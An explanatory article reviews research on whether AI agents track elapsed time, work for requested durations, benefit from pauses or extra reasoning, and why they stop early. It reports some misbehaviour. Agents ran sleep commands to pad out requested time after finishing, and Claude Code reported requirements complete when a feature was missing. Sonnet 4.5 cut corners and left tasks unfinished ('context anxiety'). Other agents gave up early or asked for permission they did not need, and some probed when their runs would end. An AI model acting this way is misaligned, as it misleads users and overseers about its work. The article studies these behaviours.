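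The length of the transcript is a rougher guide. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates after the run correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48, so the agents could have produced estimates about this good just by judging the transcript's length. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that the estimates still correlated with runtime at 0.4 after controlling for length, which would mean that they contained some further information. The later paper does not settle whether they did.

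Agents also pick up times from one another. In the Village's shared chat, an agent that had seen another's time estimate typically gave one within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. Once, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it. The error was small, but the three agents' agreement was not additional evidence that the figure was right.

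Some agents may look for timing information that nobody gave them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs.

### Estimating a finished job

To measure how much agents depend on these cues, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took each agent's finished runs on 23 AgentTime tasks. Ten were science questions from GPQA Diamond, ten came from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and three were terminal tasks from TUA-Bench. None of the runs had a requested duration. The researchers asked "How long did it take you to complete this task?" and collected two answers in each of five conditions:

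| What the agent could use | Result |
|---|---|
| The finished session, its usual tools and a tool that returned the elapsed time | Almost exact |
| The finished session and its usual tools | Close |
| The finished session, with all tools disabled | Close |
| A rebuilt transcript, sent to the model without the harness | Close |
| A rebuilt transcript without timestamps or other time cues | Off by a typical factor of 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable 5.1 and Astra |

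With the time cues in place, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07, or less than a minute on a ten-minute job. Disabling the tools barely changed this, since the clock readings were already in the text. Removing those readings made Sol's error about five times as large.

Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from the science questions. Without them, the typical misses in the stripped transcripts were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. This is possibly because answering such a question is nearly all reasoning, which the stripped transcripts left out along with the time cues. The model saw only a question and a short answer, with little to indicate whether it had worked for twenty seconds or ten minutes. On the other tasks, it could still see a long list of commands and results. Because the researchers removed the reasoning and the timestamps together, missing timestamps may not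 account for the whole fivefold increase.

The agents also differed in how readily they gave a number without evidence. Given a stripped transcript, Astra gave none in 29 of its 46 first replies and Fable gave none in 8, so the researchers asked them again for a best estimate. Sol always gave a number and was the furthest off. An agent's readiness to name a duration is therefore weak evidence that it had a clock reading.

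Garikaparthi's recall experiment in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* is closest to the stripped condition. Each model estimated, right after a short job and without timestamps, how many seconds its response had taken. GPT-4o typically answered 42 seconds for jobs that took 8, GPT-5 answered 32 for jobs that took 19, and OLMo3-7B answered 30 for jobs that took 27. OLMo3's answer was nearly right, but Garikaparthi considers this a coincidence. The answers all fall between 30 and 42 seconds while the true times range from 8 to 27, as one would expect if the models had a stock answer for short jobs. When GPT-4o worked as an agent, it reported "30 seconds" for runs that had lasted ten minutes. The models were also no better at telling which of two jobs took longer after doing the work than before.

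### Knowing that longer text takes longer

Wang and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose the token-time hypothesis, which is that models treat tokens as units of time and use the length of a text to infer how much real time has passed. To test it, they showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot conversations with replies of very different lengths and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. The models were right 67 to 92% of the time without the token counts, and 93 to 100% when the prompt included them.

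However, the prompt also stated that the same model had written every reply at a constant speed. The longer reply must then have taken longer, so the models only had to compare two lengths, not estimate how long either reply took. This assumption doesn't hold for a coding agent, because a one-line command can start an hour of tests.

The researchers then added timestamps that contradicted the token counts, so that the longer reply had taken less time. Two reasoning models correctly went by the timestamps 94% and 99% of the time. Two large models without built-in reasoning did so 40% and 49% of the time, and two small ones 16% and 13%. So some models judge by length even when they are given the actual times.

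*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents take account of elapsed time when nobody asks about it. In the test conversations, the user returns to something the agent has already looked up or done, and the agent can either answer from the earlier result or call the tool again. A published specification is probably still valid after an hour, while a share price may be out of date after a minute. The researchers scored 18 models on how closely their choices matched those of human annotators, with 50% being chance.

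Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. The versions of each conversation differed only in their timestamps, so a person reading the same text could not have told them apart either. With a timestamp on every message, the highest score was still no more than 65%. The models tended to call tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, as though the number of turns measured the age of the information. The Qwen3 models quoted a timestamp in their reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

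A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect, but further training on human choices produced large gains in small open models. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better without special training. Training can make an agent less likely to overlook timestamps, but an agent that receives no timestamps lacks the information it would need.

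### Working for a requested time

An agent doesn't need to sense time to work for a set period, because it can check a clock as it goes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by adding an instruction to each AgentTime task, telling the agent to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, and each requested duration was typically four times the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours across all tasks. Every agent could read a clock and stop whenever it chose, but a hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the task's longest requested duration. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested duration.

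| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical miss | Slope within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9 times | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8 times | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2 times | 0.90 |

A slope of 1 means that runtime grows in proportion to the requested time. When the researchers asked for 16 times as much time on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable's slope looks better, at 0.59, when it is fitted to all tasks together, but only because the longer requests went to harder tasks, which take longer anyway.

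Fable worked longer than asked on 79% of its shortest requests, by a median factor of 1.8, and stopped early on 89% of its longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. On most jobs it took about as long as the work seemed to need, regardless of the time requested. The requested time made much more difference on open-ended jobs, where there is always something left to improve. In one optimisation contest, when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61.

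Many of Fable's overruns on short requests began before it had checked the time. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes before checking the clock "so I can pace this against the 1 ...", and it answered at 15 minutes. The lack of an internal clock contributed directly to this overrun, because nothing in the text showed that ten minutes had passed. But Fable had a clock tool throughout, and calling it at the start would have given it a time to count from.

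Good control of working time doesn't require good forecasts. Astra followed requested durations far more closely than it had predicted its own runtimes.

### Does the gap come from the model or the harness?

Fable ran in Claude Code while Sol and Astra ran in Codex, so part of the gap could come from the harness. It can't explain why Sol and Astra differ, since they shared one. To separate the two influences, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses of Fable and Astra on 18 exam questions and 16 agentic jobs, with requests of up to 80 minutes. That left 98 comparable runs for each combination. The slopes within a task were:

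| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Changing the model moved the slope by about 0.7, while changing the harness moved it by about 0.15. In both harnesses, Astra responded strongly to the requested time and Fable responded little.

Punctuality depended more on the set-up. Astra was on time in 61% of its runs in Codex but only 27% in Claude Code, where all its misses were late. The connection may explain some of this difference, because the swapped runs went through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, and Astra's median step then took 25 seconds. A run with a 75-second request has less than four seconds of leeway, so one such step can easily make it late.

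The researchers checked the effect of OpenRouter by repeating some question runs through it with the same harness. Fable's typical miss fell from 3.8 to about 3, roughly as much as it had fallen with the harness swap, but its slope moved by only 0.06. OpenRouter is therefore unlikely to explain the 0.7 difference in slope between the models. The experiment still covers only two models and one wording of the request, and the researchers ran most combinations of task and duration only once.

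### Filling the time

An agent can run for the requested hour without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 agentic runs that Astra had ended on time. In 11, Astra was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may also be useful. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command, which makes the computer wait for a set period. Including the exam questions, Astra did this in 14 of 158 runs. Sol did it in 3 of the 13 on-time agentic runs that the researchers read.

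Fable did something similar on one science question. It was asked to work for 75 seconds, had an answer after about 20 seconds, and then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

None of this suggests that the agents needed a rest. The instruction required them to work for the full period, and once the job appeared complete, waiting was the easiest way to reach the required time. A user might have preferred an early answer with a note that the work was done, but the request did not offer that option. Fable, which so often stopped early, was still working at the end of all four of its on-time agentic runs. Finishing on time is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses its time, and whether additional work improves the result is a separate question.

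### Deadlines that aren't tight

An agent can finish before a deadline, so a fast agent can often ignore one. Claude Code did not ignore the deadline in subaud's experiment of April 2026. It wrote three small programs under two sets of instructions. One told it to take its time, and the other warned that a customer demo was due the next morning and the code had to ship that day. subaud ran each version twice and did two more runs that combined the deadline with a list of quality rules.

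The urgent wording didn't reliably make the agent faster. In the first round, it took 85, 103 and 88 seconds with the deadline, compared with 110, 103 and 164 without it. In the second round, it took 300, 720 and 420 seconds with the deadline, compared with 63, 384 and 240 without it. The code reviews found more serious bugs in every deadline version. One of these versions lacked a required feature, although the agent had reported all six requirements complete.

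subaud argues that an agent with such poor time estimates can't tell whether a deadline is tight. That is true in general, but it doesn't explain these results. With the deadline, the agent estimated 25 to 35 minutes for each program. Even if those inflated estimates had been right, it would have had hours to spare before the next morning. The urgent language itself seems a likelier cause than any calculation of the time available.

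The experiment is also too small to settle much. It had one author and six runs with a deadline alone, and another AI agent reviewed the code. The unhurried prompt also told the agent to "build it well", while the deadline prompt had no equivalent, which could explain some of the difference in quality. Adding the four quality rules to the deadline prompt raised one program's rating from 5.5 out of 10 to 7.75 in the first round and 8.75 in the second.

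### Deadlines that can run out

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave two copies of a chat model, GPT-5.1-chat-latest, four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer as manager and candidate. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. When the models were given the limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4% of negotiations, compared with 32% when every message also showed the seconds remaining. When the limit was five to nine messages rather than a number of minutes, they agreed at least 98% of the time, so they could negotiate under a constraint.

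The models could have worked out much of the elapsed time because their instructions gave the speaking rate. An average message of 93 words took about 37 seconds, leaving room for roughly six messages in four minutes. In a follow-up, Sehgal and colleagues told the models to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. GPT-5.1-chat-latest then reached a deal in 36% of negotiations, up from 2% in the same batch and above the 24% it reached with a countdown. So it struggled with the original deadline at least partly because it did not make the calculation unless told to. The same instruction helped the older GPT-4.1 less than a countdown did, and GPT-5-mini reached slightly fewer deals with it than with no help.

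A countdown may also work partly by making a model hurry. Models closed more deals when each message warned that the deadline was approaching, without giving the time left, than when each message included a countdown. Repeating the original time limit in each message helped much less. In one batch, it raised the rate of closed deals from 2% to 7%, while the countdown raised it to 23%.

These results don't apply directly to coding agents. Only five of the ten model configurations improved reliably with a countdown, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals under any condition. There was also no human comparison, and people who are told a time limit once and have no watch may do badly too.

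### A missing clock is a different problem from stopping early

Every model discussed here lacks a direct sense of time, and this is a real limit. When an agent writes "we have been at this for hours", it may be reading a log or guessing from a long transcript. An agent can avoid most of this difficulty if it runs a clock command both before it starts and when it thinks it has finished.

Poor control of working time is not the same kind of limit as lacking an internal clock. Neither Fable nor Astra has an internal clock, and both could read an external one. Yet when the researchers asked them to work for an hour on the same Terminal-Bench task, each in its usual harness, Fable stopped after 18 minutes and Astra after 61.

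## Does an agent that asks to pause or reflect need to?

People who stop to think keep thinking as time passes, but a language model computes only while it reads and writes tokens. An agent can therefore pause for an hour without thinking, or do a lot of thinking in half a minute. Whether a pause would help depends on whether the agent uses it to write more reasoning tokens, wait for a tool or another agent, end its turn and resume later, or rest.

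### What happens during a pause

An agent that reasons for longer is computing the whole time. The model does one round of calculation for each token, so 2,000 reasoning tokens add 2,000 rounds, each able to use the results of earlier ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured Fable 5.1 at about 80 tokens per second, and at that speed 2,000 tokens take about 25 seconds.

While an agent waits for a tool, the model computes nothing, but another program is running, and its result will give the model new information. CrewAI, which makes software for building agents, supplies a tool for such waits. According to CrewAI's *Wait Tool*, agents without such a tool either check a slow job repeatedly or give up before it finishes. In the tool's description, CrewAI also instructs the model not to use it to pace a conversation, because waiting "only lets clock time pass".

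Agents often do need to wait for a job to finish, but they can be bad at choosing how long to wait. Microsoft's *Tell me when* describes agents that fail to watch an inbox for a reply because they don't know when to check it. In the forum post *Agent is waiting seconds instead of milliseconsd*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports an agent that waited 3,000 seconds and then 5,000 during a browser test, over two hours in total. The user suspected that it had meant milliseconds. Agents can learn to do better. In *Learning to Wait*, by Yifei She and colleagues (2025), agents in a simulated computing cluster learned to make few unnecessary checks and still notice quickly when a job was done.

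When an agent ends its turn, the model stops working on the job until the harness sends it another message. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, stay the same in the meantime. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of Claude and Codex sessions, most of these gaps between turns are short, but they span seven orders of magnitude. If the user types "continue", the model receives the same text after a minute as after a month, unless the harness has added a timestamp or trimmed the history.

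An agent that ends its turn by promising to think the matter over will not do so. If it needs more reasoning, it can usually write it out before ending the turn, without asking the user for anything.

Rest helps people because they tire, but a model's weights don't wear out during a session, so an idle hour has nothing to restore. The closest thing to tiredness is a context window crowded with failed attempts and old output, which can influence what the model writes next. Pausing leaves that text in place, while starting a fresh session with short notes removes most of it.

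Idle time therefore can't improve an agent's work by itself. Extra reasoning, new information or a fresh context can, and the agent may get any of these during a pause.

### How much does extra reasoning help?

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested what happens when a model has to keep reasoning after it tries to stop. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. When the model tried to write the marker that ends its reasoning, they blocked it and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it recounted and found three.

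Forcing the model to continue raised the number of problems it solved from 15 to 17 out of 30 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The gain had levelled off by the sixth time the researchers blocked the marker, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The improvement is small, and this model is far behind current ones, but the raspberry example shows that a model can stop reasoning when a little more reasoning would have corrected its answer.

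Forced continuation usually achieves less than that. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, analysed the published outputs of s1 and ran four other models on the same competition. Most answers didn't change after an added "Wait". After a second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time. Some answers changed back and forth. One model said 9.11 was larger than 9.8, corrected itself after the first "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after the second. Averaged over repeated runs, adding "Wait" twice raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points in three of the four models and made no difference in the fourth, which was by far the most accurate.

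Wu also cut reasoning short, which gives clearer evidence that models need some of it. Two models that normally write short solutions began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below the length they would have used. The s1 model, which writes much longer reasoning, could still solve some problems with only a third of it. So a model can need reasoning tokens, but one that writes thousands of them may be writing many more than it needs.

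Past some point, more reasoning can make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to show this effect, although the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks however long they reasoned. The useful amount of reasoning also depends on training. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised excess, its accuracy peaked at 77.1%, with about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Very long reasoning can also exceed the context window. When Muennighoff and colleagues prompted their model to use up to 512 steps, its responses to 12 of the 30 competition problems no longer fitted, and its score fell sharply.

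Simply comparing long and short answers would exaggerate the harm of length. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled responses until one was under a set length, and found that stricter limits gave better accuracy. They suggest that the model tends to give short responses when it is on the right track from the start, while long ones include wrong turns and backtracking. If so, the wrong turn caused both the length and the error, and cutting the response short would not have helped.

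Current coding agents also gain little on most tasks from working longer, which includes running tools as well as reasoning. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared GPT-6 Astra's scores at the longest and shortest working times they requested for each task, which typically differed by a factor of 16. With the longer time, its score was unchanged on 64% of tasks, higher on 23% and lower on 13%. They ran each combination only once, so some of the rises and falls are probably due to chance. On some tasks, the score couldn't rise because the agent had already solved them in the short run. Extra time could still make a large difference on a single task. Fable scored 36% on one desktop task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

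An agent may also be a poor judge of whether its work needs another look. In an early ProgramBench study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to score their own programs without seeing the official tests. Both overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points on average, and their estimates had little relation to how well they had done. In a later study, Opus 5 usually underestimated its score. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each tried to rebuild the PHP programming language, both recognised that the job had gone badly but guessed a score of around 70%. The true scores were 7% and 14.5%. A few test results would probably have helped either agent more than more reasoning about the same text.

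In these experiments, the researchers decided when to lengthen or shorten the work, rather than responding to an agent's request for time to reflect. The results show that extra reasoning can help, but they don't show that agents that ask for it need it more than agents that don't.

### Do words such as "wait" do any work?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" before they check a step. The word could bring about the check, or it could just be how people, and so models, tend to begin one. Muennighoff and colleagues compared several ways of continuing after blocking the end marker twice. Converted from percentages, their results were:

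| How the reasoning continued | AIME 2024, of 30 | MATH500, of 500 | GPQA Diamond, of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't: the model stopped by itself | 15 | 465 | 114 |
| With no added word | 15 | 451 | 109 |
| With "Alternatively" | 15 | 461 | 118 |
| With "Hmm" | 15 | 465 | 118 |
| With "Wait" | 16 | 465 | 118 |

Extra reasoning lowered two of the three scores when no word was added. When "Hmm" or "Wait" was added, no score fell, and the model got four more science questions right on GPQA Diamond. An added word therefore seems to affect what follows, but choosing "Hmm" or "Wait" changed the total by only one problem out of 728.

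Other researchers have instead suppressed such words. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), making "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but" and a few similar words less likely shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens and barely reduced accuracy. Inserting a single "wait" made further ones up to a hundred times more likely over the next 20 tokens. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports a similar reduction in length on text, image and video tasks, without a loss of overall performance.

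*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers a reason why removing words like "wait" does so little harm to performance. Some checks merely reaffirm what the model has already written, and the model tends to assign a low probability to the first word of these checks. Blocking "wait" only when its probability was low shortened the output and preserved performance. The model could still use other words to begin a check when it needed one.

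The two sets of experiments are compatible. Adding "Wait" where a model would otherwise end its reasoning trace affects whether and how it continues. If "wait" is unavailable in the middle of a trace, the model keeps reasoning and can start a check with another phrase. The check improves the answer, and "wait" is only one way to start it. An agent's "let me step back" may work similarly when more reasoning follows, though these experiments tested single words in reasoning traces, not remarks to a user. If the agent ends its turn with that sentence, no reasoning follows for it to influence.

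### Idle agents in the AI Village

The largest record of agents choosing to wait comes from the AI Village. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* covers 6,070 logged pauses in which agents there chose to remain idle. The research initiative AI Digest launched the Village with four agents running two hours a day, and according to Asterisk it has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day.

The agents estimated time accurately when they had timestamps. Across idle pauses, the typical error in their estimates more than doubled. The post doesn't give the error in minutes or indicate whether the agents overestimated or underestimated the wait. Larger errors are to be expected, since an idle interval leaves no text from which to judge its length. The later AgentTime paper doesn't include the Village data.

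The post also doesn't explain why the agents waited. AI Digest's timeline of the project suggests some ordinary reasons. Login failures kept agents from uploading their work to GitHub, and Grok 4 was stuck for days on problems with its computer's interface until Claude 3.7 built its website for it. An agent in that position may have nothing useful to do until another agent or a person helps. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summaries, which carry a warning about inaccuracies and don't explain individual pauses. The 6,070 pauses show that agents often idle when they have the option, but not that they need to.

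An agent in a group may also repeat what the others say about time, as two agents did with a third's claim of "80+ minutes". Agents copy other claims too. In *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, Carrigan quotes the Village team on a false claim by OpenAI's model o3 that it had a contact list of 93 people. The belief spread to every agent and wasted more than eight hours. If one agent announced that it was time for a break, the others might well agree, but their agreement would be little evidence that any of them needed one.

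### Claude's advice to go to sleep

Claude's bedtime messages to users included "call it a day" and "go garden" (IBM, 2026). Sam McAllister of Anthropic, who called the habit a "character tic", wrote that Claude sometimes told him during the day to go to sleep. He found the advice useful when it was right, but sometimes too "coddling". The daytime messages show that a correct reading of the clock can't fully explain the habit.

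Users proposed at least three other explanations. Some pointed to Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and asks it to attend to users' wellbeing and avoid encouraging excessive use. Others suspected that Anthropic wanted to save computing power by ending long conversations. Writing in Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both unlikely, because Claude receives no information about how much someone uses it and Anthropic had just arranged to buy more computing capacity. The lack of usage data is evidence against a feature that responds to hours of use. It is weaker evidence against a general habit of suggesting rest, such as character training might produce, because Claude could have that habit without knowing how much anyone uses it.

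The advice to rest doesn't fit the third explanation, which is that the chat had become too long for Claude to handle well and Claude was politely asking for a new one. If that were so, the advice would be an indirect report of a real limit. But one user quoted by Fortune was told to rest and that "we'll pick back up in the morning". If the user returns to the same chat the next day, it will be just as long, whereas opening a new chat would help at once. A better test would be to hold the topic and the apparent time of day constant and see whether the advice becomes more common as the chat grows.

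The advice concerns the user's rest, so it is only indirect evidence about an agent that claims to need rest itself. But it shows that a model can recommend rest when there is little reason to, so similar statements about the agent's own work are weak evidence that it needs to pause.

### One request, three kinds of pause

Suppose an agent is repairing a sales report that lists some orders under the wrong day. It has tried three fixes, and its context window holds 120,000 tokens of code, test output and failed patches. It then writes, "I need to step back and reflect."

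In one version, the agent immediately writes 2,000 reasoning tokens, which takes about 25 seconds. It lists its three fixes, notes that all of them changed the code that displays dates, and decides to check whether the dates are already wrong in the database. It has received no new information, but its context window now contains the comparison of the three fixes, and its next command can depend on that comparison. The agent's request was accurate in that the job needed more reasoning. But the agent could also have used the 2,000 tokens to restate its old theory in new words, as Wu's models often did.

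In another version, the agent ends its turn after the sentence about reflecting, and the user returns an hour later and types "continue". The model receives the same 120,000 tokens as before, plus that sentence and one new word. If it now finds the bug, it uses reasoning it could have done an hour earlier. Luck may also play a part, because models usually choose tokens partly at random, so two attempts from identical text can end differently. To test whether the delay helps, an experimenter would need many runs, with "continue" arriving after one second in half of them and after an hour in the rest. A scheduled test might finish during that hour and show that only orders from New Zealand are wrong. The agent would then do better after the hour, but only if it read the test result.

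In the last version, the agent writes a 1,500-token note with the symptom, the failed fixes and the relevant files, and the harness opens a fresh session that contains the note but not the old history. The failed patches can no longer lead the agent back to the display code. But if the note omits a log line that gave the database's time zone, the agent loses its best clue. Writing the note also takes reasoning, which might have been enough to solve the problem without a fresh session. To separate the effect of writing the note from the effect of removing the history, the experimenter could add the same note to the end of the old session in half of the runs. If the agent still finds the bug more often in the fresh session, removing the old text helped.

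## Why do agents stop before the work is finished?

Most early stops happen because the model writes a closing message while it still has resources left. But some runs end because they hit a limit, and other limits make the agent's work worse as the run goes on.

### Limits that can end or spoil a run

An agent can keep working after its context window fills up, because the harness can shorten the history. But it's hard to choose what to drop before anyone knows which details the remaining work will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes these choices as irreversible and recommends storing the full record outside the window, where the agent can look things up again.

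Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried relying on notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for itself. According to Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. Devin performed worse with these notes alone than with Cognition's own system for summarising the history. In some cases the model used more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem.

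An agent's work can also get worse before its context window is full. In a post about harnesses for long-running work, Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills. The post gives no figures for how accuracy changes with length, so it doesn't show when stopping would be sensible. An agent that wraps up with a third of its window free might be giving up too soon, or it might be avoiding mistakes it would have made in that last third.

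Other limits come from the connection between the model and the harness. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 in Codex through OpenRouter, two runs of the same task ended with an error before Fable had finished the work or chosen to stop. In both runs, the model wrote a response that reached the maximum length, Codex sent the partial response back, and the provider rejected it. One of the runs failed the same way when the researchers repeated it.

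A user's usage allowance can also run out partway through a job. Anthropic believes the Claude Code bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning used up allowances faster than users expected, because the service had to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused.

### Context anxiety

In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt Devin around Sonnet 4.5, the first model it had seen keep track of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarised its progress and settled on fixes sooner. It also ran fewer tools at once, which uses up the window more slowly. These behaviours are reasonable for an agent that is running out of context.

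But Cognition also saw context anxiety: Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room left in its context window. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though it gave very precise numbers. That precision doesn't show that it had read a counter, just as Sol's readiness to name a duration didn't show that it had a clock reading. Cognition doesn't describe what token information Devin gave Sonnet 4.5, so the error could have come from the model itself or from something in its context.

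Cognition first told the model not to wrap up early. An instruction at the start of the conversation wasn't enough, so Cognition had to add a reminder at the end of the prompt. It got better results by switching on a test version of the service with a context window of one million tokens, while never letting Devin use more than 200,000 of them. The model then stopped taking the shortcuts.

This change separates the limit the model thought it had from its actual limit. Devin still couldn't use more than 200,000 tokens, so it had no extra room to work in, and the history could grow just as long as before. If Sonnet 4.5 had been cutting corners because it couldn't cope with a long history, it should have kept cutting them after the change.

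The result also suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was responding to how much space it seemed to have left, not how many tokens it had used. Suppose it started to wrap up whenever its window seemed three-quarters full. That would happen at 150,000 tokens with a 200,000-token window, but at 750,000 with a million-token window, and Devin never reached 750,000. A model that always wrapped up at 150,000 tokens would have done so with both windows.

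However, Cognition published no data on this, such as the number of sessions, how often the model stopped early, or how much the larger window reduced the problem. The million-token service was in beta and may have differed from the standard one in other ways. Cognition also didn't report the reverse test, in which the real window shrinks but the model is led to expect the same size.

### Compaction and context resets

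Anthropic saw the same behaviour from Sonnet 4.5 in its own harness. To deal with long histories, it tried compaction, which keeps the same session going, and context resets, in which the harness clears the window and starts a new agent with a document describing the state of the work and the next steps.

Anthropic explains that context anxiety can persist in Sonnet 4.5 after compaction because compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. This is a little surprising, because compaction frees space, so an agent reacting only to a lack of space should stop rushing to finish. Perhaps the summary still reads like the record of a long session, which prompts the model to finish up, but Anthropic doesn't test this explanation.

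Resets worked, but they made the harness more complicated, added tokens and delays, and depended on the handoff document containing everything the next agent needed. A reset also removes the old text, so Sonnet 4.5 might have improved because it no longer seemed to be running out of room, or because it no longer had a long and distracting history to work from. Cognition's larger window is better evidence for telling these two explanations apart, since it left the history in place.

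Anthropic then ran its newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the same harness. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the model no longer wrapped up early and that the resets had become "dead weight". The harness post says only that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. Its author dropped the resets and let each build run as one continuous session, compacting the history whenever it grew too long.

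If a newer model can do this work in one session, the early stops were a feature of Sonnet 4.5, or of how it responded to signs that its context window was filling, rather than an unavoidable result of a limited window. Both accounts come from the same company, though, and neither includes a count of early stops before and after the change of model.

### Stopping after half an hour

In a preliminary study on ProgramBench, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of how complex the program was. Anthropic's Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes, and its runtimes varied more with the task. Opus 5 also scored higher, with 96.8% to Sol's 82.0%.

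An earlier pair of models differed in the same direction. Opus 4.8 worked about five times as long as GPT-5.5 on average but passed only slightly more of the tests (65.1% compared with 60.5%).

Sol left work undone on ProgramBench, but probably not because it had filled its context window. The study doesn't report how full the window was, so it can't rule this out directly. However, Sol seldom stopped early when the researchers told it how long to work, and many of their requests were for much longer than half an hour. Sol in Codex can evidently keep a session going for longer when the user asks, although it spent some of that time waiting.

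Sol may have worked for about 30 minutes because ProgramBench tasks are similar enough for it to do a similar amount of work on each before judging the program good enough. This is more likely than Sol aiming for 30 minutes, since its median natural runtime across all AgentTime tasks was much shorter. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say Sol tends to stop when it considers a task finished, and it usually overestimated the quality of its programs.

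Sol and Opus 5 also ran in different harnesses, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the model. Runtime doesn't measure the amount of work, either. If Sol generates text faster than Opus 5, it may have done more in its half hour than the runtimes suggest.

### The Claude Code complaint of April 2026

Around the start of April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted a long complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page (issue 42796), saying that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* traced the post to her through a LinkedIn message.

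TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that Laurenzo analysed more than 6,800 sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls. One of her measures, the number of "stop-hook violations", rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day. A hook is a piece of the user's own software that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can inspect what is happening and return a decision, and one type runs when the agent stops at the end of a turn. Laurenzo's hook flagged turns where Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for permission it didn't need.

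Ten violations a day is a lot for a team to deal with, but the figure combines several kinds of behaviour. The rise from zero shows a change in Claude's behaviour only if the hook was already running in early March, which TechRadar's account doesn't establish. The complaint may not be independent of the script log that benvanik described. Both use the term "load-bearing" for extended reasoning and rely on a script that catches attempts to stop, so they may draw on the same sessions.

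Laurenzo suspected that Claude was reasoning less. She found that its work had got worse around the time Anthropic began hiding the model's reasoning from users in February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that this change affected only the display, but he confirmed that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that other users suspected Anthropic was saving computing power for its newer model Mythos, which the company denied.

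The dates of the three product changes that Anthropic later blamed for the wider complaints show which of them could have caused the stops that Laurenzo counted:

| Change | In effect | Type | Could it explain stops that began in March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Setting | Yes, the timing fits |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Harness bug | Only later ones |
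| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | System prompt | No, it came after the complaint |

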